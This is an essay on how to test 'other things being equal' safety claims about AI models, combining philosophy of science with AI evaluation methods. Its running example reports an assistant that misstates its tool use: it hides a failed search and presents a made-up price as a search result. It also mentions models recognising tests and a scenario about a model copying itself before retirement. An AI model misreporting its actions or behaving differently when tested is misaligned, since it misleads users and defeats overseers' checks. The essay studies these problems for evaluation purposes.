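# Testing whether an AI model is safe "other things being equal": sampling real use and controlling known conditions

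## What a safety claim with an "other things being equal" proviso says

A *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") safety claim is a claim that an AI model behaves safely provided no interfering condition is present. One example is "this assistant does not mislead users about the tools it used, other things being equal", where the assistant is a chat-based language model that can use tools such as web search. It would mislead users if, say, it reported a search it never ran. An interfering condition is a feature of the situation that can make the model depart from the claimed behaviour, and a search service that breaks down halfway through a task may well be one. People often leave the proviso unstated, which makes it hard to tell what evidence would count for or against their safety claims.

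According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), writers on economics have used "other things being equal" clauses since at least 1295, and Alfred Marshall turned them into a method in 1890. Marshall's economist studies a complicated question one piece at a time and puts the inconvenient causes "in a pound called Caeteris Paribus". Marshall was clear that those causes keep acting while the economist temporarily ignores them. Similarly, someone who tests an assistant with a search tool that always works is ignoring tool failures, which will still affect people whose search tool sometimes fails after the assistant is released.

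### The four parts of the claim

Companies test their models on narrow tasks and then make sweeping claims from the results, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI*. The claim about tools is easy to overgeneralize in the same way unless whoever makes it specifies the model version and its surrounding software, the behaviour, the conditions, and the tolerated rate.

"This assistant" refers to a model together with its scaffold, the software that feeds it inputs and turns its outputs into actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, compare a model that answers a short written scenario with the same model working inside a scaffold. In their example, the written scenario states that the developer will retire the model tomorrow and asks whether the model would copy itself. Inside the scaffold,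 the model finds the same news in an email, among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and office gossip, and nobody asks it anything. They conclude that answers to the scenario are unlikely to be representative of how the model behaves inside a scaffold, though they concede that their evidence is preliminary. Neumann and Singh likewise stress that the components around a model mediate and adapt its behaviour. This matters for the claim about tools, because a bare model can at most pretend to have searched, whereas the same model in a product can run a search, receive an error and hide it.

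The behaviour needs a definition that a grader can apply when labelling each response as showing the misbehaviour or not. The grader may be a person or a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tracks twenty kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT. One category, "Lying About Tools", covers misstated tool outputs and invented results. Another, "Calculator Hacking", covers a model that uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. The phrase "mislead users about the tools it used" covers both, so an evaluator who reports only on "Lying About Tools" has tested a narrower claim than the one stated.

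Graders also have to give the same response to the same task the same score, whether it comes from a test or from real use (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026, *The Evaluation Differential*). Otherwise a change in grading looks like a change in the model.

The conditions in the claim are the model's context, which is everything it receives when it acts: instructions, earlier conversation, tools, files and the surrounding software. This overlaps a little with the description of the assistant, so a sensible division is to count software that is the same for every user as part of the assistant, and whatever changes from one conversation to the next as context. Vishwarupe and colleagues also count cues of format and phrasing, such as wording typical of a benchmark. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the general reason for including all this: safety depends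 on how systems, users and contexts interact, and the skill that lets a model tutor a chemistry student can also help someone do harm.

A context distribution is how often each kind of context occurs in a stated body of use. The body of use must be stated because it may exclude some kinds of context. Williams and colleagues, for example, sample production traffic, meaning the conversations and tasks that a released model handles for real users, but only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude business customers on the Enterprise plan, developers who use the model through its programming interface, and every conversation with an attached file. If an assistant habitually misreported what it read in attached files, their sample would not show it.

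The last part of the claim is the tolerated rate of misleading behavior. "Does not mislead" implies a rate of zero, but measured rates are higher. Williams and colleagues sampled traffic from two OpenAI models between December 2025 and March 2026 and found 65.0 incidents of "Lying About Tools" per 100,000 assistant turns for GPT-5.2 and 206.8 for GPT-5.4. With a ceiling of 100 per 100,000 (an invented figure), GPT-5.2 would pass and GPT-5.4 would fail. But these rates cover all the sampled traffic, including conversations with broken tools, while the ceiling in a ceteris paribus claim applies only to conversations that satisfy the proviso.

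### Comparative and exclusive, definite and indefinite

"Other things being equal" has two meanings, which the philosopher Gerhard Schurz distinguished in *Ceteris paribus laws* (2002). A comparative proviso holds other factors constant while one factor changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that more alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more probable, other things being equal. An exclusive proviso requires that disturbing factors be absent. For example, planets move in ellipses, other things being equal, only if no significant force other than the sun's gravity acts on them. Another large force would violate this proviso even if it stayed constant. Nancy Cartwright suggested "other things being right" as a better translation of "ceteris paribus" in this second sense.

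A comparative claim about the assistant needs a baseline, most naturally the model it replaces. Such a claim can be true of an assistant that often misleads people, provided its predecessor did so just as often. The proviso holds constant only the factors that replacing the model does not itself change. If the new model runs twice as many searches as the old one, it has more occasions to misreport them, and a tester who forced both models to search equally often would remove part of the effect.

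A tester can check a comparative claim without knowing which other factors matter, because randomly assigning cases to the two models evens out those factors, apart from chance differences. According to the encyclopedia, however, a positive result strongly confirms the claim only for the population the cases came from.

Exclusive provisos can be definite or indefinite. A definite proviso lists the conditions it excludes, so the claim becomes an ordinary generalisation that whenever the assistant is in use and none of the listed conditions holds, it behaves as described. An indefinite proviso excludes anything that interferes, without listing it. The encyclopedia's example is "Birds can fly", since one can rule out broken wings and oiled feathers and still find further exceptions. Lange (2002) gives an easier case. In the eighteenth-century British navy, only aristocrats became commissioned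 officers, unless the man was an aristocrat's protégé, or there was fraud, or he had shown conspicuous gallantry, "or something like that". Lange holds that listeners tacitly agree on what else belongs on that list, but Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) deny that claims with open-ended provisos have testable content.

The claim about tools can take any of these forms. The conditions and rates in the table are illustrations.

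| Proviso | The claim about tools in that form |
| --- | --- |
| Comparative | In the same conversations, with the same instructions and tools available, this model misleads users about its tools no more often than the previous model did. |
| Exclusive, definite | The assistant misleads users about its tools in at most 1 turn in 10,000, provided every tool responds without error and no instruction tells it how to describe its sources. |
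| Exclusive, indefinite | The assistant misleads users about its tools in at most 1 turn in 10,000, provided nothing interferes. |
| Comparative and exclusive | Provided every tool responds without error, this model misleads users about its tools no more often than the previous model did in the same conversations. |

A ceteris paribus safety claim, as defined at the start, is exclusive and in practice usually indefinite, which makes it the weakest kind. In *Ceteris Paribus and Ceteris Rectis Laws* (2014), Schurz explains that a claim with "all others being equal" covers all values of the remaining factors, whereas one with "all others being right" asserts only that the connection holds at some values. Read strictly, the indefinite version is therefore true of an assistant that describes its tools truthfully in just one favourable setting. The claim is stronger only if it lists the required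 conditions or if people share an understanding of them, as Lange describes.

### One failed conversation, four claims

People can easily mistake the ceteris paribus claim for three others: that the assistant is safe in every context, that it is safe on average in current use, and that it can behave safely. An example of a single failure shows how these claims differ. Suppose a user asks the assistant to look up the price of some flooring and work out the cost for three rooms. The search tool returns an error. The assistant then types a multiplication into the browser tool, using a made-up price, and presents the answer as a search result. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this behavior calculator hacking, though its description does not include the error or the made-up price.

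"Safe in every context" is now false. It has neither a proviso nor a tolerated rate, so one case is enough.

The claim "safe on average in current use" is hardly affected, because it depends on the rate over the whole distribution of contexts. For calculator hacking, Williams and colleagues measured 35.2 incidents per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.4, so the claim would hold if the ceiling had been set at 50 but not if it had been set at 10. Either result is of little use to someone whose contexts are unlike the average. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that its makers test on a dataset with very little snow, and a customer who meets snow on nearly every trip. An employee whose office network blocks the search tool is in the same position. Vishwarupe and colleagues also prove that two models with the same average can behave quite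 differently from one context to another.

The assistant did not write "my search failed", but it very probably can, so the claim that it is *able* to behave safely still stands. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define a capability roughly as what a system would usually succeed at if it tried, "barring unfavorable background conditions", and contrast it with a propensity, a tendency to behave in a certain way. This definition has a proviso of its own, which may be why people confuse capability claims with ceteris paribus safety claims. But it also includes the condition "if it tried", which the ceteris paribus safety claim does not. The safety claim is therefore false of an assistant that could describe its tools truthfully but does not do so in undisturbed conditions.

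What happens to the ceteris paribus claim itself depends on the error message. If the proviso is definite and lists tool errors, the conversation falls outside the claim and has no bearing on it. If the list omits them, the conversation counts as one failure towards the tolerated rate. With an indefinite proviso the parties must first agree on whether a tool error is interference, and a developer who wants to keep the claim has an obvious motive to answer yes. (A comparative claim would have to wait until someone had put the previous model through the same conversation, error included.)

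Williams and colleagues remark that unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behaviour. A safety claim that excludes these failures may well be true, but it leaves out ordinary events in which users are more likely than usual to be misinformed.

### Shielding and sampling

Shielding, one of two broad ways to gather evidence for the claim, means removing, fixing or balancing known interfering conditions in a test. A tester might give the assistant a search tool that always returns the same pages, keep the instructions identical, and run the same set of requests many times. A further round could make the tool fail in half the runs, chosen at random. This first shows what the model does when a given condition is absent, and how much its behaviour changes when the condition is present. Shielding also guards against confounders, which are conditions that vary along with what the tester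 is comparing, so that their effects can be mistaken for the model's own tendency. For example, the rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 come from different months, and users may have been asking for different things. Williams and colleagues warn that updates to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, confound their comparisons of misbehaviour over time. A harder case is a model's ability to recognise tests, which a tester will not shield against without having thought of it. When OpenAI trained its o3 model to avoid covert actions, their rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in tests, but OpenAI cautioned that the model's growing ability to recognise tests may have confounded the result.

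Sampling takes random contexts from production traffic and has a grader label what the model did in them. It mainly measures how often the misbehaviour reaches current users. Nobody needs to list the interfering conditions beforehand, because the common ones turn up in the sample about as often as they do in use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets three requirements for inferring deployment behaviour from a test: enough cases, inputs that represent deployment, and results that generalise beyond the particular test items. A random sample comes close to meeting the second requirement almost automatically, at least for the part of use it covers, while a shielded test deliberately sacrifices it. Neither method guarantees enough cases. OpenAI's experiments with sampled conversations could not measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

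Before using a sample to test the ceteris paribus claim, however, someone must remove the conversations in which an excluded condition was present, because the claim limits the rate only among the rest. This is mostly clerical work when the proviso is definite and the logs record the conditions it lists, but when the proviso is indefinite, it is unclear which conversations to remove.

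## Philosophical arguments on whether such claims can be tested

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1980s about indefinite provisos in the generalisations of economics, psychology and biology. Economists hold, for example, that when demand for a good rises, its price rises, other things being equal. Sometimes demand rises and the price does not, perhaps because the government has frozen it, but economists keep the generalisation. Philosophers disagree about whether economists are entitled to keep it and what evidence could require them to abandon it. Most of these arguments also apply to the claim that an AI assistant does not mislead users about its tools, other things being equal.

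### False or empty

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marc Lange formulated the central dilemma in 1993 and attributed it to Carl Hempel. Without a proviso, the version of the claim that allows at most 1 misleading turn in 10,000 is false of both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, because their measured rates of lying about their tools were well above that. Adding "provided nothing interferes" keeps the claim from being false, but may leave it without content. If anything that makes the assistant mislead people counts as interference, the claim amounts to "the assistant does not mislead users, except when it does", which is true of any assistant, including one that lies in every second turn.

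Hüttemann (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, separates the problem of meaning from the problem of evidence. The first is what would have to be the case for the claim with its proviso to be true, and the second is what observation would count for or against it. Solving the first may leave the second open. A developer could, for example, define "nothing interferes" as "the model is in its undisturbed state" and still leave testers unable to tell when the model is in that state.

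### The argument that open-ended claims are untestable

Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) hold that the problem about evidence has no solution when the proviso is open-ended, meaning that nobody could spell it out even with the best possible knowledge. Kowalenko (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus-Laws: A Naturalistic Account*, reports that they set aside as uninteresting any proviso that is merely shorthand for a list the speaker could give, or that stands in for a list further research would supply.

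1. To test the claim, a tester needs a prediction that could fail, such as "in this conversation the assistant will describe its tools truthfully".
2. The claim yields that prediction only with the help of a further premise, that nothing is interfering in this conversation.
3. Nobody can establish the premise, because there is no complete list of interfering conditions to check the conversation against.
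4. When the assistant does mislead the user, a defender of the claim can therefore always reject the premise and keep the claim.
5. So no result counts against the claim. It is untestable, and it does not qualify as a scientific law.

A customer or regulator who relies on a safety claim has at least as much reason as a scientist to want it to be testable, even though the claim doesn't need to be a law of nature. The first four steps therefore apply unchanged to customers and regulators.

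Earman, Roberts and Smith do allow sentences of this kind a modest use. They propose that someone who asserts that smoking causes cancer signals that certain data exist and that a research programme is under way to fill in the rest. Someone who says "The assistant does not mislead users, other things being equal" would then be announcing some encouraging test results and an intention to work out the exceptions. Clark Glymour objected that two oncologists with different data and different research plans could then never agree that smoking causes cancer, since each would be signalling something different. Two laboratories that had tested the same assistant in different ways would have the same problem.

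### An independent explanation for every exception

Pietroski and Rey (1995) compare the proviso "other things being equal" to a cheque. Whoever asserts the claim promises that every exception has an explanation supported by evidence other than the exception itself. In the flooring conversation, where the assistant invented a price after its search failed, the developer can keep this promise because the server log records the error, and an engineer could have found it without reading the assistant's reply. Saying only that something must have thrown the model off would not be enough. On this account, the most relevant evidence is a record of each disturbance from a source other than the model's behaviour, and a failure with no such record counts against the claim.

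The requirement is far too easy to meet. Earman and Roberts gave the example "other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity". Many spheres do not conduct, but each has a molecular structure that explains why, and a chemist can confirm that structure independently, so the claim meets the requirement. James Woodward showed that "all charged particles accelerate at *n* metres per second squared" also meets it, for any value of *n*.

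The same argument works for the opposite claim about the assistant, that it *does* mislead users about its tools, other things being equal. Every truthful turn is then an exception, and each has an independent explanation, such as a search that worked or a system prompt that told the model to admit failures. If the claim and its opposite both pass the test, passing is little evidence for either.

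Gerhard Schurz proved in 2001 that the requirement amounts to little more than assuming that every outcome has some identifiable, deterministic cause. The encyclopedia adds that this assumption fails wherever chance is involved, as it is in most chat models, which usually pick their words partly at random. If a tester ran one conversation a thousand times, the assistant might report the failed search honestly 998 times and dishonestly twice, even though the context was the same each time.

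### Shared practice

Lange agrees that some provisos are worthless. Someone who boasts that she can run a four-minute mile, and after each failure adds "except on this track" or "except on sunny Tuesdays in March", has committed herself to nothing. Lange thinks scientists' provisos are different because training in a discipline teaches people which exceptions count.

According to the encyclopedia, Lange narrows the list in two ways. First, scientists include only factors that arise often enough, and cause large enough deviations, to matter for their purposes. A comet that wiped out life on Earth would stop prices from falling when supply rose, but economists need not mention comets. Second, scientists may leave out cases outside their discipline's purpose, even common ones. For example, an ecological law relates an island's size to the number of species of a given group, such as birds, that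 live on it. The law fails badly for an island full of crowded chicken farms, but ecologists can ignore this because they are not trying to explain farming.

Unlike comets, tool errors happen regularly, and they change what the assistant does. A community of testers that followed Lange would therefore have to name them as interference instead of leaving them to a vague "and so on". On Lange's account, part of the relevant evidence is about the testers themselves, including which exceptions they wrote down before the results came in and whether others in the field would have written down the same ones.

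This works only if there is a settled practice. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, say that AI evaluation has no mature theory of which features of a context matter, and that researchers do not yet know which cues most strongly elicit deception. Appealing to a discipline's purpose is also difficult because developers and users may have different purposes. A developer may regard broken search tools as outside the purpose of an honesty test, much as the ecologist regards chicken farms. The user whose search broke has a different purpose, and Lange's account does not settle whose purpose sets the boundary.

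Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock also accept that a useful generalisation may hold only over a limited range, but they define the range by interventions. Someone sets one variable to different values, leaves alone everything it does not influence, and checks whether the generalisation still holds. It must hold for at least two values, and the wider the range the better. Lange replies that two values are too few to tell a law from an accident. For the assistant, Woodward and Hitchcock's approach would replace "nothing interferes" with a stated range, for example that the ceiling holds whether the search tool takes one second or thirty to respond.

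### A tendency that shows when disturbances are absent

John Stuart Mill denied that laws have exceptions. A balloon does not fall, but Mill held that the true law is that heavy bodies *tend* to fall, and that the resistance of the atmosphere also acts on the balloon. Nancy Cartwright used this idea to explain why scientists create artificial conditions. When they remove every disturbing factor, they can observe the power of the one under study directly. She adds that they can also learn something about messier situations this way, but only if the factor keeps the same capacity from one situation to another.

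Cartwright makes the main philosophical case for shielding and also identifies its assumption that the tendency seen in the test operates in ordinary use too. Without this assumption, a tester who gives the assistant a flawless search tool and neutral instructions, and finds that it reports its searches truthfully, learns nothing about ordinary use. The assumption fails if the model behaves well because it recognises the test.

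Hüttemann uses the idea to explain what the claim means. On this account, "other things being equal, the assistant describes its tools truthfully" means "the assistant is disposed to describe its tools truthfully". A disposition is what a system would do in given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. The new claim no longer needs the proviso "other things being equal", because an assistant can have the disposition even in a conversation where something prevents it from showing.

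Peter Lipton objected that someone still has to specify when the disposition shows itself, and saying "when nothing interferes" brings back the original dilemma. Hüttemann answers that the disposition shows fully in isolation, when no other factors are present, even harmless ones. Nobody then has to decide what interferes, although complete isolation never occurs.

Hüttemann argues that researchers can test a claim about conditions that never occur by approaching those conditions. He compares Newton's first law, that bodies keep moving in a straight line unless forces act on them, with an invented rival on which bodies *rotate* unless forces act on them. No one is likely ever to observe a body free of all forces, but if an experimenter weakens the magnetic field around a moving charged particle, the particle's path gets closer to a straight line and no closer to rotation. Hüttemann therefore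 keeps Pietroski and Rey's demand for independent explanations and also requires evidence of what the system would do without the disturbance, which researchers get by varying the disturbance in an experiment or a calculation. This added requirement resolves Woodward's example, because the particle's acceleration approaches zero as the external fields shrink, so the evidence supports only *n* = 0.

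A tester could treat the assistant the same way, making the search tool fail in 40% of runs, then 20%, then 5%, then none. If misreporting declines as the tool failures do, the result supports "disposed to be truthful" over the rival "disposed to mislead unless something stops it", which predicts that misreporting will persist. This answers step 4 of the untestability argument fairly well. The defender of the claim can still blame a disturbance for any single misreport, but not for a misreporting rate that stays high as the disturbances disappear.

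Isolation is harder to transfer from physics to AI models. A model with no user, no instructions and no tools cannot mislead anyone about tools, so the tester has to count some of the context as part of the system and treat the rest as disturbance. Hüttemann allows this in physics, where the system may be a particle together with a particular field. For an AI assistant, though, choosing the setting is a substantial decision, and the result holds for that setting.

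Earman and Roberts raise a more damaging objection. A tendency can be present and yet be overridden by stronger ones, so it is unclear how citing it explains what actually happens. Physicists can reply that they have laws of composition, which give the joint effect of several factors from the effect of each alone. Hüttemann's example is a carbon monoxide molecule, whose energy levels physicists work out by describing its rotation and vibration separately and then combining the two. He concedes that such laws probably do not exist outside fundamental physics, though he thinks local rules of thumb could take their place. To work out from shielded tests how often an assistant misleads its users, a tester would need a rule for combining the effects of a failed search, an impatient user and an instruction to sound confident. Without such a rule, the tester may establish the disposition beyond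 reasonable doubt and still not know how often the assistant misleads users.

### What normally happens

At least for biology and the social sciences, Schurz reads "other things being equal, birds can fly" as "birds normally can fly", which implies that most birds can. One reason for this reading is that if "other things being equal" only excludes interference, however common the interference is, some odd claims count as correct, such as "other things being equal, no tyre blows out" and "other things being equal, there are no clouds in the sky".

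If the claim means that the assistant normally does not mislead users, a random sample of conversations tests it directly, and no conversations need to be removed first. The flooring conversation stays in the sample and counts as one failure, even though the search tool was broken.

Kowalenko gives a good counterexample to accounts of this kind. Sea turtles have long lives, other things being equal, and biologists may well count this as a genuine law, yet the vast majority die within an hour of hatching. How long turtles usually live is a poor guide to how long one lives if nothing eats it. Sampling an assistant's real use can mislead in the same way. On an office network that blocks most searches, an assistant disposed to be truthful might rarely have the chance to show it, and a sample from that office would mostly record what the assistant does when its search fails.

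Schurz's reason for linking what is normal to what is frequent also fits new AI models badly. He argues that organisms, and products of cultural evolution such as cars, usually work because those that didn't work did not last. For example, turning a car's ignition key normally starts the engine. A model released last month has not been through this kind of selection.

"Most" is also a very low bar for safety. GPT-5.4 did not lie about its tools in about 99.8% of turns, so it normally did not lie about them, but its rate of lying was still about twenty times the ceiling of 1 in 10,000. Replacing "normally" with a number easily fixes this and makes the claim an ordinary statistical one about a stated body of use. Wolfgang Spohn's variant shows why the body of use matters. He takes normal conditions to be those that mostly hold in the small region of space and time that people inhabit. If search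 tools become less reliable next year, the normal conditions will have changed, and this year's sample will describe the old ones.

### The factors a study controlled for

Kowalenko starts from what researchers do in practice, using three studies of whether smoking in pregnancy harms a baby's lungs. The studies measured the time a newborn's outward breath takes to reach peak flow, as a fraction of the time the whole outward breath takes. A low fraction usually indicates weaker lungs. Mothers who smoke also differ from other mothers in many other ways, so the researchers used multivariate regression, which fits a single equation containing smoking and the other suspected factors. One can then change the amount of smoking in the equation while holding the rest fixed.

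In the Australian study, Stick and Burton (1996) began with thirteen factors and found that five predicted the fraction individually: the baby's age, its breathing rate, asthma in the family, the mother's high blood pressure, and her smoking. They concluded that among babies whose mothers smoked more than ten cigarettes a day, the fraction was lower by 0.049, other things being equal. Kowalenko takes "other things being equal" to refer specifically to the known interfering factors that the researchers controlled for. A baby that departs from the prediction because one of those factors has a different value therefore does not refute the claim. But if a departure is statistically significant when all the factors have their specified values, the researchers would have to recheck the data or revise the model.

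No study lists every factor, and Kowalenko says that leaving a factor out implies that it makes no difference as far as the evidence shows. Hempel had remarked that predicting the motion of a double star assumes the absence of both magnetic forces and "angelic" influences. Kowalenko lists the absence of magnetic forces explicitly and leaves the absence of angelic influences implied. If new data showed that angels affected the motion of stars, astronomers would have to add them to the list.

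Suppose an evaluator of the assistant controlled for tool errors, conversation length, and instructions about how to describe sources. The claim then means that the assistant stays below its ceiling at stated values of those three conditions. This claim is testable, and the evaluator cannot excuse bad results by adding a fourth condition without admitting that the claim has changed. But it supports no conclusions about situations in which any of the three conditions falls outside its stated range.

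Earman, Roberts and Smith could object that Kowalenko has changed the subject, because they had set aside provisos that are shorthand for a definite list. He replies that working scientists do not distinguish between factors not yet discovered and factors that nobody could ever discover, since nobody knows what the best possible knowledge would include. This seems right for AI models, where the list of known disturbances is still growing.

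Kowalenko raises another problem, which he admits he cannot solve. The three smoking studies controlled for different things. The Norwegian one included family income and parental allergies, while the British one used ethnic group and social class and looked at babies born prematurely. Strictly, they support three different claims, and it is unclear how the US Surgeon General could combine them into the single statement that smoking in pregnancy reduces lung function. Two laboratories that both announce that an assistant is honest, "other things being equal", may likewise have tested different claims.

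The implied part of the proviso is probably the greater worry for safety. Kowalenko himself calls this part a fairly weak claim about what people currently know. An evaluator who never considered whether the model recognises tests has implied, without evidence, that recognising them makes no difference.

### Dispositions in AI evaluation

Voudouris and colleagues bring the dispositional view to AI directly. A wine glass is fragile because it would break if someone struck it hard enough, even if nobody ever does. Similarly, they argue, a model's capabilities and propensities are facts about what it would do, and its score on a test is only one manifestation of them. They write the quantity that evaluators should measure as

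p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour of interest, such as misreporting a search. π stands for the properties of the context that may cause the behaviour, such as whether the search failed, how urgently the user needs an answer, and whether anything suggests that someone will check the logs. θ stands for the hidden properties of the particular system. The whole expression is the probability of v given π and θ. To measure it, an evaluator keeps the system fixed, varies π, and records how the probability changes. The result is a curve, or a surface if several properties vary, and cannot be reduced to a single number.

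They use the same expression for capabilities and propensities, but they say a capability shows in how behaviour changes as a task gets harder, and a propensity in how it changes as the incentives change. Admitting that a search failed is not difficult, so the claim about tools is mainly about a propensity.

Voudouris and colleagues deny that an average score measures a disposition. They give the example of someone with no theory of heat who dips eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, into a cup of tea. Five of the eight react, so the person reports the temperature as 62.5%. The figure would tend to be higher for hotter tea, but it depends on which indicators were lying around, and it gives no basis for predictions about temperatures outside the range. They object on related grounds to red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Red-teaming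 covers a small region of contexts chosen for being adversarial, so it cannot show whether a failure needs contrived provocation or would occur widely.

They do concede that a score from an unbiased, representative sample converges on something real, namely the expected proportion of successes in further samples of the same kind. The relation between the two quantities is simple. If w(π) is the share of conversations whose context has the properties π, a random sample estimates

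R = Σ w(π) · p(v | π, θ)

where the sum runs over all the kinds of context. The average R mixes the disposition with the frequency of each context, and the two cannot be recovered from R alone.

Suppose, for example, that searches fail in 5% of conversations. Model A misreports 2% of the failed searches and is otherwise truthful, while model B misreports in 0.1% of all conversations, whether or not the search fails. Both models therefore have an average misreporting rate of 0.1%. If an outage raises search failures to 50%, model A's rate rises to 1% and model B's stays at 0.1%. Evaluators could have predicted this difference from the two curves but not from the averages.

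The method requires choosing the right properties to vary and defining them before the test, independently of how the model performs. Voudouris and colleagues admit that current theory gives little guidance on the choice. They are encouraged by the history of the thermometer, whose inventors made progress despite wrong theories of heat because they stated their assumptions openly and could correct them. The proposal is still a research programme, and no data yet support the honesty measurement they sketch.

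### Abilities and attempts

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) develop the idea that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also use this idea. Harding and Sharadin put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that models have intentions. In their more exact version, a model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, such as a style of prompt, its output reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task.

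They propose a behavioural test for "trying". The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. If a user asks for 23 + 34 and the model answers 57, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with "plus" should not. A model that answers 57 because the user told it to answer 57 to everything fails the test, even though 57 is correct. The evaluator repeats this over many questions and several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs on which the model did not try, and checks whether the rest are reliably correct under at least one set of conditions.

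This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do but a bad way to test a safety claim. In the flooring conversation, a tester could replace the error with a successful search and see whether the assistant's account of what it did changes. If the assistant claims to have searched either way, its account is not directed at accuracy, and the protocol discards the conversation, even though a safety claim is about such conversations. Requiring success under only one set of conditions has a similar effect, because the assistant could pass with one careful prompt that makes it truthful.

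The same features are much more useful for assessing *dangerous* abilities. Someone testing whether a model can write convincing misinformation wants to find the most favourable conditions for it, and should not take refusals as evidence of inability. Harding and Sharadin note that some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, may be cause for concern even if the model shows them in only one situation.

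### What a defender of sampling can answer

The best reply to Voudouris and colleagues is that many safety claims are about a particular deployment. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, an imaginary expert on Ming vases who has merely memorised a large number of them. Kevin has no general ability to detect forgeries, but an auctioneer who only shows him vases he has memorised can safely employ him. Similarly, a company that wants to know how often an assistant will mislead its present customers wants R, with weights taken from those customers' use. Even a full description of the assistant's dispositions would not give the company that number without the weights, and measuring them requires a sample of use.

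A random sample of real use needs no list of conditions, and it includes conditions in combination. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and without laws of composition nobody can safely infer the effect of a combination from the effects of its parts. An experimenter will have to leave most of these combinations untested. A random sample will also miss many of them, but mostly those that users rarely meet.

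A sampler can recover part of the curve by sorting the conversations by whether the search failed and computing a rate for each group. This is weaker than an experiment, because searches may fail more often on long or obscure requests, and the length or obscurity may itself lead the assistant to make things up. An experiment that made searches fail at random would remove that confounder.

The defender has no good answer about contexts missing from the sample. If no customer in the sample had an outage, the sample gives no estimate of what the assistant does during one, whereas an experimenter can cause an outage on purpose. Voudouris and colleagues count extrapolating to conditions that nobody may ethically create among the main attractions of their approach, and a method that only observes what happens is even less able to do this.

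## What a random sample of use can show, in numbers

A random sample of conversations estimates how often an assistant fails overall, whereas a ceteris paribus claim sets an upper limit on how often it fails when nothing interferes. Simple algebra relates the two rates, so a sampler can sometimes confirm the claim without knowing what the interfering conditions are.

### From the overall rate to the undisturbed rate

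Let π be the share of turns in which an interfering condition is present. (Voudouris and colleagues use the same letter for something else, the properties of a context.) Let h be the failure rate in those turns and q the failure rate in all the others. The overall failure rate is then

r = πh + (1 − π)q

Since πh cannot be negative, (1 − π)q cannot exceed r, so

q ≤ r / (1 − π)

Suppose the assistant misleads users about its tools in at most 3 of every 100,000 turns, and something interferes in 20% of turns. Then q, the rate of misleading turns when nothing interferes, is at most 3/0.8, or 3.75 per 100,000. The claim that q is at most 1 in 10,000 is therefore true of this assistant, even though nobody has identified any of the interfering conditions.

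The bound needs only a limit on how common interference is, even a loose one, and not the complete list of interfering conditions that Earman, Roberts and Smith considered indispensable. With r at 3 per 100,000, the claim can be false only if something interferes in more than 70% of turns. A critic who objects that nobody knows π when the proviso is indefinite still has to maintain that most conversations are disturbed. On Schurz's reading, undisturbed conditions are the normal ones and hold most of the time, so π is below one half and q is less than twice r.

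The sampler learns much less from a high overall rate. Suppose r is 30 per 100,000 and π is again 0.2. An assistant with q = 0 would have this overall rate if h were 150 per 100,000, because 0.2 × 150 = 30. So would an assistant with a rate of 30 in both groups, or one that never misleads anyone when something interferes but does so 37.5 times per 100,000 when nothing does. The claim is true only of the first assistant, but the overall rate is the same for all three.

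A high rate refutes the claim only if interference is very rare. Williams and colleagues measured 206.8 lies about tools per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4. For q, the rate in undisturbed turns, to be as low as 10 per 100,000, something must have interfered in at least 0.2% of turns, even if GPT-5.4 lied in every one of them. Failed searches alone might be that common, so a defender of the claim could still blame interference.

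### Excusing failures after seeing them

To find out whether interference explains a high failure rate, someone has to sort the turns into disturbed and undisturbed ones, and when and how they do this matters a great deal. Suppose a sample of 1,000,000 turns contains 300 failures. A reviewer who reads the failures before deciding whether something interfered can always find something, such as an ambiguous question or an unusually long conversation. If the reviewer excuses all 300, then π is 0.03%, h is 100% and q is zero. The same procedure would give q = 0 for any assistant, so the result is no evidence about this one.

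Writing the list of conditions beforehand prevents this, but the reviewer must also apply the list to the successful turns. Suppose the developer lists ten conditions in advance, each occurring in 20% of turns independently of the others, and none affecting the assistant. About 89% of all turns then contain at least one listed condition, as do about 268 of the 300 failures. A reviewer who checks only the failures will excuse those 268 and report 32 failures in roughly a million turns, or about 3 per 100,000. A reviewer who also excludes the successful turns with a listed condition will report 32 failures in about 107,000 turns, or about 30 per 100,000, which matches the assistant's actual failure rate.

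*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that evaluators register their harm categories, sampling strategy and decision criteria before anyone decides about deployment. For a claim with a proviso, evaluators should also register which conditions are excluded and how they will detect them, such as by checking server logs for failed searches. If a person or model has to judge whether a condition was present, that judge should not see how the assistant responded.

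### How many turns without a failure

The calculation so far took r as known, but a sampler has to estimate it. If an assistant fails at rate p and the turns are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n turns is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

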